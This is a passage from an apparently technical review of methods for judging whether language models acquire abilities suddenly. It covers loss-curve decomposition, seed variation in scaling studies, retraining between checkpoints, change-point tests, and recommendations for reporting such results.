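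Their first test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits over 10,000 steps, taking a reading every 20 steps. Grouping the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but failed to isolate carrying. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, barely more than the 45 to 50% expected for the tens or hundreds digit when adding random numbers. In the best POLCA group, 97% of the digits involved a carry, and the group contained about three quarters of the carries that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers.

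This is good evidence that POLCA can find a skill that ordinary loss curves miss, but weaker evidence that the network learned the skill suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerated most, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. By this rule, 36% of the POLCA groups had one and none of the ordinary groups did. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, and the rule depends only on when that point occurs, so a small or slow change can meet it.

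Random directions still produced a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had a hidden breakthrough. So carrying can be separable from other skills without a late jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute most of the difference in hidden breakthroughs to how they chose their own directions. About nine tenths of those directions came from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may favour late changes.

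They also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and measured every 200 steps. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For one group, the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, the projected loss dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss stayed smooth. Along another direction, phrases that rename the noun before them moved one way while similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the other.

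These groups are harder to check than carrying, because the researchers described them after finding them and refined the descriptions by hand. The check matters because a projected loss is not the actual loss of any network. If the loss on an example falls suddenly along one direction and rises along another, the network's predictions may not change at all. Any smooth curve can also be written as a sum of abrupt ones, so the pieces are informative only if they correspond to real skills.

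POLCA also needs closely spaced checkpoints. Saving the arithmetic run only every 1,000 steps, the usual spacing in Pythia, would have given 10 readings instead of 500. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that such dense sampling may not be feasible for larger models, and that the groups would then be harder to find. Computing the curvature also takes a lot of compute, although their tests suggest that directions requiring less compute would still recover carrying.

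### When the output changes and the loss does not

The loss can also stay smooth through a sudden change for reasons unrelated to averaging. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* places a transition at steps 230 to 250 of a 600-step run, using a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare with five seeds. Around that point, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed nothing unusual.

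Checkpoints must be at most about six steps apart to guarantee that three fall within a band of 20 steps. The methods section does not give the spacing, and it uses "steps" and "epochs" for the same axis, although an epoch is normally a full pass through the data. The printed examples of the model's vocabulary, from steps 150, 250, 350 and 500, fit a slower change. The paper describes step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as inside it, while the number of different correct words grew fastest from step 250 to step 400. On that evidence, the change could have taken a quarter of the run.

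Averaging over five seeds counts in favour of a real transition, because an averaged curve can't rise more steeply than the steepest individual run. If the 20-step band is right, all five networks changed at almost the same time.

However, the model wrote its text by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next character. Suppose the probability of "o" after "y" climbs slowly from 49% to 51% and overtakes that of a space. The loss barely changes, but the model switches from always writing "y" to always writing "yo". The researchers say their measures avoid the scoring problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described because they are continuous, but greedy decoding introduces a threshold before the researchers count any words. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the smooth loss hides a jump inside the network.

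### Learners who do not resemble their average

Averaging over separate runs can also turn sharp jumps into a gradual curve. In van der Wal and colleagues' 14-million-parameter models, the timing of the first change of state varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 700 steps. If an ability appeared instantly at that change in every run, the mean over many runs would still take about 1,800 steps to rise from 10% to 90%.

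Psychologists met this problem in the 1950s, when they averaged the learning curves of people and animals. Murray Sidman, a founder of the experimental analysis of behaviour, held that group statistics give no information about individual subjects (*Sidman or statistics?*, 2021). In 1956, William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter, each parameter in these curves either stands alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on time. A quadratic curve $a+bt+ct^2$ therefore keeps its shape, but an exponential $a+be^{-ct}$ does not, because $c$ is inside the exponent. A logistic curve changes shape for the same reason.

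In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 people who each discovered a rule all at once during a 100-block task. The discovery times centred on block 50, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The average curve rose smoothly and looked like none of the 50 individual curves. To recover the jump, Smith and Ell lined up the individual curves at the block where each person began a long run of good scores, then averaged them.

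The same treatment of real data, from an experiment where people sorted striped patterns into two categories, showed accuracy rising by 40 percentage points between two neighbouring blocks of six trials. People averaged 56% correct before that point and 97% after it.

Lining up learners in this way can also create a jump. For learners who are right 75% of the time and never improve, the first block with at least five correct answers out of six averages 89% and the block before it 59%, because the rule selects a good block that follows a bad one. Smith and Ell guarded against this by requiring good scores to last and by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the change. At the accuracy levels people actually reached, the method hardly exaggerated the jump.

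Individual animals often learn quickly too, but not always. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* reports that 20 rodents mostly moved between levels of performance within 10 to 20 trials. The estimates used windows of 19 trials, so some of the changes may have been faster. Harris fitted a separate curve to each rat, as Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) had suggested. The rats often started responding late, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. These curves were fitted just as well by a model in which an association grows smoothly and the rat responds once it passes a threshold, so even a single animal that starts responding late may not have started learning late.

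Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, add that averaging within a training session hides fast changes even when researchers study one animal at a time. They recommend aligning animals by a behavioural criterion before averaging their brain recordings. Deep learning researchers could align runs in the same way, as long as noise alone can't satisfy the criterion.

### One run per size

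Scaling curves have the opposite problem, because they usually rest on a single run at each size. Suppose that every run either fails or succeeds completely, and that the chance of success rises steadily across five successive sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with only failures below it and only successes above. The threshold could fall between any two neighboring sizes. There is a 41% chance that the scores go up and down, and a 2% chance that all five models have the same result.

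*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that real networks can behave like this. The researchers trained small transformers to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size, and to add, with 200 seeds per size. They then tested the networks on longer problems than any in training. The counting networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 items and tested on 60, while the addition networks were trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40. The researchers varied size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

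At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. With one seed, the scaling curve for counting showed a sudden leap, and with another it rose almost in a straight line, even though the training data and settings were the same. These two seeds were the most extreme of 250, as measured by the emergence score and a companion index of linearity. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is closer to a series of separate draws than to one network growing.

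The difference between the mean and the most common result explains how a jump can come from a gradual change. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the mean score is

$$\bar y = p\,\mu_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,\mu_{\text{failure}},$$

where the two $\mu$ values are the average scores in each cluster. The mean moves in proportion to $p$. The most common result stays in the failure cluster until $p$ reaches about 50% and then switches to the other. If successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, a rise in $p$ from 45% to 55% adds 9 points to the mean but 90 points to the most common score.

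In the addition results, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more evenly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared suddenly.

The researchers interpret the smallest size with a successful cluster as the minimum capacity for the task. For addition, this was three layers or two heads per layer. Most runs still failed at that point, and the most common result improved only at larger sizes. It is hard to tell how abruptly successful runs first appeared. Layers come in whole numbers, so there is nothing to test between two and three, and if all 200 runs fail at one size, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Some smaller networks may therefore be able to learn the task but very rarely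 do so.

Changes in the success rate can also produce a U-shaped curve. On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider, while successful runs (those above 50% accuracy) got steadily better. The mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. Random variation between runs could also contribute to the U-shaped curves that Wei, Kim and colleagues found in large models, but we can't check this with only one model per size.

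### Clusters in a pretrained model

To study larger models without training hundreds from scratch, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They ran this procedure 80 times for each mixture with the smaller model.

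| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25%, the level of guessing |

A score near 0% is worse than guessing, which means the model was not giving valid answers. Much of the split between the clusters therefore reflects whether a model relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, not how much it knew. The split is still relevant to emergence, because a large model's sudden gain on an exam may also come from learning the format.

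With 10% MMLU data, the larger model scored around or above chance in every run. The researchers compare this with the effect of scale in the addition task. But the larger model also went through its data five times and the smaller one twice, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

A third experiment used 80 seeds per setting to study how small networks turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer networks applied one rule more consistently, but in some of them it was the first-auxiliary rule.

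Mean accuracy can also jump, as it did on this task when the researchers raised the share of sentences that favour the English rule to 10%. It rose from near zero to 80%, while the seeds still split between the two rules. The mean therefore changes gradually only if the success rate does.

### Real jumps at unpredictable sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps disappear under a continuous metric. However, scoring each addition problem by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which is continuous, still produced two clusters. On MMLU with 10% exam data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster ($p<0.001$). Loss also revealed clusters among weak models whose accuracies were all near zero. In contrast, the distribution of total loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

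Successful and failed runs therefore differ in what they learned, whatever the scoring rule, which is evidence against the view that scoring creates all the jumps. The results count equally against the claim that an ability belongs to a certain model size, because runs can succeed well below the size at which most do, or fail well above it. Repeating a single-run scaling study with new seeds could therefore move the threshold.

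The results are also relevant to Wei's argument that the flat part of a curve cannot be used to predict the rise. If 5% of runs succeed at some small size, a single run has a 95% chance of failing, but the chance that 80 runs all fail is 1.7%. Some of the flatness may therefore come from too few runs, although more runs would not help at a size where success is impossible.

Searching many tasks turns up more jumps that occur by chance. Suppose a company trains one model at each of two sizes, and each model has a 50% chance of success on each of 40 tasks. On average, the smaller model will fail and the larger one succeed on ten of these tasks, even though size made no difference. Most of Wei and colleagues' few-shot thresholds depend on a single largest model, so some of them could be chance jumps of this kind.

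### How far this carries over to full pretraining

The evidence for this mechanism is strong in the small tasks, because hundreds of complete runs show the clusters clearly. A success rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs, compared with 16 points with ten. But counting and addition networks learn a single task and are tested on problems longer than any they trained on, where chance differences between runs tend to be largest. A language model learns from far more varied text, and there may be several ways for it to acquire many of its abilities.

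The Qwen2.5 experiment uses a real language model but covers only a small part of real training. All the runs shared the same pretrained weights except in the layers that the researchers replaced, which could make them more alike than full training runs. But replacing those layers damaged the model, and the runs had too little data to recover fully, which could make them less alike. The share of exam questions that split the runs into two groups therefore can't be used to estimate how often full runs would split.

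PolyPythias offers some evidence from full pretraining, where only two of 50 runs were outliers, far from an even split. However, every model did better than chance on the tests used to identify those outliers, and such tests are the least likely to divide runs into successes and failures. The models also stop at 410 million parameters, far below most of the sizes at which Wei and colleagues reported emergent abilities. Ten seeds per size could reveal an even split at that scale, but if only 20% of runs succeeded, there would be an 11% chance that all ten failed.

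## Testing a claimed transition: narrowing the bracket, retraining between checkpoints and change-point tests

Training with more seeds can show that a jump recurs, but finding how long it took in any one run requires measurements between the checkpoints that bracket it. Researchers can often make these measurements after training has finished.

### Retraining inside the bracket

A training run can in principle be repeated exactly from the same inputs, so researchers can restart from the last checkpoint before the change and save much more often until they reach the first checkpoint after it. The restart needs the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator, and the same batches in the same order. If the replay ends with exactly the same weights as the original later checkpoint, the new checkpoints almost certainly match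 the states the original run passed through.

Repeating steps 1,000 to 2,000 of a Pythia run would take 0.7% of the run's computation. Saving the model every 50 steps would add 19 checkpoints and narrow a 1,000-step bracket to 50 steps.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* goes further and saves no checkpoints on the first pass. Its one-layer transformers trained for 30,000 steps on modular addition, which wraps around at 97 as a clock does at 12. Every 100 steps, the program recorded the loss, the accuracy, the overall size of the weights and a hash, a short code that changes if any weight does. The author then chose steps by a fixed rule, retrained each run from its seed and saved checkpoints only at those steps. At each one, the program compared the hash, training loss and weight size with those from the first pass and stopped the run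 if any didn't match.

Before the main experiment, the author resumed training twice from each of three checkpoints and required every weight, optimizer value and raw output to match bit for bit. Comparing accuracy would have been too weak a check, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same score. The author also checked that no restored copy shared memory with its checkpoint. Shared memory would have let training on one copy silently change the starting point of the next.

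All of this ran on a single graphics processor. Exact replay is much harder for a large run, partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0 while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Large runs split their sums over many processors, and a different number of processors or a new software version can change the order. The resulting tiny differences can grow with further training. Engineers also intervene by hand. Google skipped some batches while training PaLM, so a replay that included them in the original order would train a different model.

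Outsiders often lack the optimizer state and training data needed to retrain between checkpoints. For example, the public checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, the model in *Representational drift in a code model*, contain no optimizer state, and its developers did not release the training data.

An inexact replay is a new run that shares the old run's history up to the restart, but it is still useful, especially over a short bracket. The modular-addition study continued each checkpoint three times with different batches and measured the response to a brief tripling of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance the study compared after 500 steps and 53% after 2,000 steps. The rest came from differences between continuations of the same checkpoint. A researcher who can't get an exact match should run several continuations and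 report how much the step at which the change occurs varies between them.

Training a model repeatedly can introduce errors if the runs aren't checked against each other. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* describes a procedure that trains the same model 28 times with the same seed, changing only how often it saves checkpoints. Six of those runs would save step 1,000, so comparing those six checkpoints would have been an easy way to test whether the runs agreed, but the paper reports no such comparison. If the runs differed, a curve combining checkpoints from several of them could bend where it switches from one run to another.

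### Choosing where to look

Some analyses take too much computation to run on every checkpoint, so researchers first search the whole run with measurements that need less. *Crosscoding Through Time* used crosscoders, which learn a shared set of internal features for several checkpoints. Training one crosscoder for three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one processor, so the researchers first measured grammar accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations (the numbers passed between layers) across many checkpoints. They then picked four checkpoints per model where these measurements seemed to shift.

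| Model | Checkpoints chosen (training tokens) | Share of training after the third |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million; 1 billion; 4 billion; 286 billion | 99% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion; 4 billion; 33 billion; 3 trillion | 99% |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million; 6 billion; 55 billion; 341 billion | 84% |

Using two signals was sensible because the activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. But the four checkpoints can't show how quickly a feature formed between them. A feature that appeared in OLMo-1B at 50 billion tokens and vanished by 2 trillion would be missing from the crosscoder analysis. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect their conclusions.

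This kind of search finds only events that show up in the first measurement. Choosing several unrelated first measurements helps, as does using part of the budget on checkpoints where nothing seems to be happening.

For induction heads, there is a formula that says roughly where to look before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, estimated the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form as

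$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The formula also explains why token counts transfer poorly between training setups, since a larger batch pushes the date to a later token count.

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which puts the predicted rise in induction score at about 820 million tokens, or step 391. The score was still near zero at step 512. The prediction is close enough to be helpful, but a team that saved checkpoints densely only from step 350 to step 450 would have missed the rise.

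A training program could also save checkpoints more often once an early sign appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models became good at copying repeated text 825 to 1,125 steps after their attention to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, passed a fixed threshold. Howe then used this 300-step window, unchanged, to forecast the transition in new runs. The transition fell within the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language. Saving every 10 steps in the window would take only about 30 checkpoints.

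Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the signal and the event, though the signal still came about 84% of the way to the event. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the signal also appeared in all ten runs that Howe designed so that induction could not form. Even an unreliable signal may be useful for deciding when to save checkpoints, because a false alarm only uses some extra storage.

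### Measuring after every step

The narrowest possible bracket is one training step, because training produces no intermediate weights within a step. Evaluating after every step therefore rules out widely spaced checkpoints as the cause of a jump, but it doesn't explain why the jump happened.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, further trained a 360-million-parameter model on ten sentences for 50 steps. Each sentence ended in a word with a close synonym, such as "longing" with "yearning". After every step, they computed

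$$\Phi=\sum_i p_i\,(G_{ig}^2-G_{ic}^2),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, and $G_{ig}$ and $G_{ic}$ measure how similar the model's internal representation of that word is to those of the correct word $g$ and the synonym $c$.

They divided the largest one-step change in $\Phi$ by the average one-step change. The ratio was 33.7 for "longing" and 4.3 for "purpose". Over 50 steps, the largest step therefore accounted for 67% of all the movement in $\Phi$ for "longing" and 9% for "purpose". The spacing and metric were the same for both words, so neither can explain the difference.

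Prakash and Dontabhaktuni argue that the jumps are "phantom transitions". They say the model's preference for the correct word grows smoothly, and only the softmax, the formula that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities, creates the jump. They report that the score gap between "longing" and "yearning" grew by just 0.009 at the step where the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95.

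These numbers are inconsistent. In a choice between two words, increasing the gap by 0.009 raises a probability of 0.5 to only 0.502, and raising it to 0.95 requires an increase of 2.94. The probability of "longing" could have risen at the expense of all the other words instead, but then its gap over "yearning" would not be the cause. The plotted gap also ignores differences in the length of the words' representations, which affect the real scores.

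The reported values of $\Phi$ are also a problem. The study gives the jump as 0.686 in one place and as a rise from −0.1 to 0.95 in another. With a similarity of 0.847 between the two words, the formula can't produce a value above $\sqrt{1-0.847^2}=0.53$, whatever the probabilities are. According to the training schedule, each step used one sentence in a fixed order, so the jump for "longing" at step 9 came during an update on a different sentence.

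To test the explanation, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni repeated the training with the word representations frozen. The jumps disappeared in two models but remained for all ten sentences in a third, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which they say they can't explain. The frozen version also learned far more slowly at the same learning rate, about 35 times more slowly in the 360-million-parameter model, and this alone could have flattened the jumps. The jumps that remained show that the word representations don't have to move for a jump to occur, but something else in the network may still have changed abruptly.

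The effect of the learning rate is probably the most useful result for checking a one-step jump. "Purpose" drifted at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and jumped at $3\times10^{-5}$. A change that fits into one large step may take several smaller ones, so it is worth running a replay at a lower learning rate as well as an exact one.

### What a change-point test returns

One common family of change-point tests goes by the name CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The version in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* takes $T$ measurements $y_1,\dots,y_T$, tries each possible split $t$ and computes the difference between the averages on either side:

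$$D_t=\left|\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}y_i-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}y_i\right|.$$

The procedure dates the transition to the split with the largest difference. There is always a largest difference, so it returns a checkpoint for any curve, even one with no transition.

If the measurements follow a straight line apart from noise, $D_t$ has the same expected value at every split, so noise alone determines the estimated date. With independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in $D_t$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1/t+1/(T-t)}$. This is largest near the two ends, so the date tends to fall there. A smooth curve that rises quickly and then levels off gets the earliest date allowed, and one that keeps getting steeper gets the latest.

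A penalised search, available in the software package ruptures, can return zero change points. In its simplest form, it adds up the squared distances between the points in each segment and that segment's average. Adding a split never increases this total, so the search accepts a split only if it lowers the total by more than a fixed penalty. The penalty guards against splits caused by noise but not against those caused by a smooth trend. Cutting a straight line in half removes about 75% of its squared variation, which exceeds any reasonable penalty when the noise is small. The search may then split the two halves as well, because they are also straight lines.

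The grammar study applied both methods, CUSUM and ruptures, to 67 kinds of sentence pair, one grammatical and one not, to find when the model began to tell them apart. The two methods did not give the same training step for any of the 67 kinds. For the nine kinds that the model got right only late in training, the average was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures.

Of the 67 CUSUM dates, 33 fall on the second or third checkpoint and eight more fall at step 28,000 or later, in a run that ended at step 30,800. Real changes could account for some of these, but smooth curves would produce the same pattern. The dates from the ruptures package fall on only five checkpoints, between steps 3,450 and 9,750, possibly because the package by default checks only every fifth measurement as a possible split.

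The researchers preferred CUSUM because it separated their groups of sentence types more clearly. But they had defined the late group by a preference that was wrong early in training and right at the end, so later dates for this group partly follow from that definition. They also describe a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the 67 CUSUM dates fall in that range.

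Irregular checkpoint spacing makes the dates even harder to interpret, because change-point methods usually use the order of the measurements and ignore the number of training steps between them. For example, a search for a shift in the average will date a change even in scores that have no transition. With the 19 checkpoints in *The Ignition Index* and at least three on each side of the split, it picks step 256 or 512 for a score that rises by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, but step 32,000 for a score that rises steadily with the number of steps.

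A single reading near 300 at step 1,000 accounts for the rise that *The Ignition Index* dates to step 256. Without that reading, the average after step 256 is about the same as before it. The paper describes the reading as a likely artefact of curve fitting. From step 4,000 onwards, the index mostly stayed between 10 and 30, below its starting value.

### A jump against a smooth curve

A better test compares how well a jump and a smooth curve fit the same measurements. The jump model has three adjustable values: the level before the jump, the level after it and the time of the jump. A logistic curve adds a fourth, the width of the transition. If the change may not be S-shaped, the comparison should also include a straight line or a power law.

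The 1,758-step logistic transition from the section on sparse checkpoints shows how spacing limits this test. With scores only at steps 10,000 and 20,000, the jump model and the logistic curve both fit perfectly, so the test can't distinguish them. With scores every 1,000 steps in between, the best jump model has levels of 0.02 and 0.90 and misses the score of 0.50 at step 15,000 by 0.40, which is 18 standard errors on a test of 500 questions. The jump model's squared errors, each divided by the noise variance, add up to about 400, while a logistic curve's would typically add up to about 7. The logistic curve's extra parameter can't account for a difference that large.

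If the logistic model fits better, its width is the result to report. If the two models fit equally well, the data give only an upper limit on the width. Without that comparison, a good logistic fit is little evidence of how sudden the change is, because a logistic curve can be steep or shallow.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the losses on individual tokens in context and finds a localised drop in each of the examples it displays. The researchers picked five examples with a strong signal from each of ten stretches of training. Such examples are the most likely to show a clear drop, so they can't represent ordinary tokens. But the researchers have published a million loss curves, and anyone could fit a power law to the same data and count how often it fits better than the S-shaped curve.

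Researchers should also run the whole procedure on curves where they already know whether a transition occurred. Howe set up runs in which induction could not form, either by removing all repetition from the data or by using a single layer. A detector that finds a transition in those runs is faulty. Adding artificial changes to real data shows which changes a detector would miss.

### When a crossing counts as a date

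A rule that dates an ability by the first score above a threshold is sensitive to noise. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of crossing by accident, a run with 154 checkpoints has a 79% chance of at least one false crossing. Requiring two consecutive readings above a fixed level, as Howe's rule does, reduces this to about 1.5%. The right rule also depends on the question, because a first crossing shows when a network could first do something, and a lasting one shows when it could do so reliably.

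The threshold should not depend on one extreme score. Howe first dated events by when a run reached half of its own highest score, but a late outlier in one Pythia run raised that maximum and made the rule fail. The 10–90% transition width has the same weakness, so it is safer to average several checkpoints on each side of the transition to get the levels before and after.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted connected straight lines to the induction score and took the first bend as the date of the transition. This uses the whole curve, but the bend can fall between two checkpoints, which makes the date look more precise than the data allow. From 100 million tokens onwards, their checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart.

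*Representational drift in a code model* gives the clearest demonstration of how a dating rule can fail. The study tracked 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", and recorded which 5% of neurons responded most strongly to each. Each set of neurons was compared with the set at a later checkpoint that had between 1.25 and 2 times as many training tokens. A set had "settled" once at least 70% of it remained at the later checkpoint and this stayed true to the end of training.

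Under this rule, which the author fixed before looking at the data, 12 sets seemed to settle, all at 1.527 trillion tokens. This happened because the record was about to end, so only the closest comparison checkpoints were available, and sets change less over a short interval than over a long one. At the same checkpoint, one set kept 61.1% of its neurons when the comparison checkpoint had 1.56 times as many tokens, which is below the threshold, and 71.7% when it had 1.25 times as many, which is above it. In a shorter branch of the run, all 169 sets seemed to settle at the first checkpoint, because nearly all the readings were above 70% from the start.

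The corrected rule, described under sparse checkpoints, requires readings on both sides of the crossing. Two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint must also give the same date. A crossing too close to the end counts as "censored", which means no verdict. Under this rule, none of the 169 sets had a date.

A rule that strict might never detect anything, so the author tested it by adding artificial settling to the measured data. The rule detected abrupt settling in at least 99% of cases at every point tested from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and found none in 338 unaltered series. It also detected nearly all gradual settling that began by 500 billion tokens, but none that began at 1 trillion or later. The result is strong evidence against abrupt settling, but not against slow settling late in the run. However, the author corrected the rule after seeing the data and tested it on the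 same series.

### From readings to a verdict

Howe's measurements of Pythia are a good case for combining these steps. The induction score is the share of attention that the best head gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. It rose from 0.019 at step 512 to 0.93 at step 1,000, the next checkpoint. Over the same interval, the models' advantage on repeated text rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats.

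The bracket is 488 steps, or about a billion tokens. If 0.019 and 0.93 are the levels before and after the transition, the 10% and 90% points of the change are at 0.11 and 0.84. Both lie inside the bracket, so the transition took at most 488 steps. That is 0.3% of the run on a linear axis and almost one doubling on a logarithmic axis.

A jump and a logistic curve fit these two readings equally well. A change-point test wouldn't help, because it could only pick one of the two checkpoints. Attention to the previous token had reached 0.37 by step 512, so part of the mechanism was forming while the induction score was still flat.

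The scores of all five Pythia runs that Howe tested rose at the same checkpoint. The runs shared a batch size and a context length, and each setup was run only once, so they provide little evidence about variation between seeds. The PolyPythias runs could show whether any seed falls outside the bracket, but they can't narrow it because they have the same checkpoints. The claim has to be about the first rise, because the 70-million-parameter model's score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

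Induction heads formed between steps 512 and 1,000, but these checkpoints don't show whether this took five steps or four hundred. Retraining from step 512 to step 1,000 and saving every 20 steps would add 24 checkpoints. If three or more of them had scores between 0.11 and 0.84 on the way up, the rise would have taken at least 40 steps. If none did, and the score didn't reverse, it would have taken at most 20.

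### What to report

Researchers who claim sudden learning should list every checkpoint or model size they evaluated, which may be far fewer than they saved. If they give a single point in training for the change, they should also give the bracket in steps and tokens. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) sets a good example. It scores how directly a quantity moved from its first value to its last over eight checkpoints, and adds that this is "not a claim about smoothness between checkpoints".

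Papers should also report the number of seeds and show a curve for each seed as well as the average. They should show any smoothed curve beside the raw one and state the smoothing method and setting, because smoothing can delay a jump as well as widen it. If the researchers chose or changed the rule for dating the transition after seeing the data, they should say so.

The last item is the result after dropping every second point. This check needs no new training, and researchers should run it twice, once keeping the odd-numbered points and once keeping the even-numbered ones. The table applies the check to the 1,758-step transition, with widths read from straight lines between the points.

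| Checkpoint spacing | Width with all points | Width after dropping every second point |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 1,840 | 1,890 or 2,230 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,890 | 1,890 or 3,240 |
| 10,000 steps | 8,000 | 16,000 either way |

At a spacing of 500 steps, the width barely depends on the grid, so it mostly reflects the network. At 10,000 steps, the width doubles when the spacing doubles, so it reflects only the grid. In the middle row, keeping half of the points happens to give the right answer, so one thinned version isn't enough.

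The same check works for temporary changes, such as dips and reversals. If dropping every second point removes about half of them, as it did with the infants' motor skills, the full set of checkpoints is probably missing many as well.
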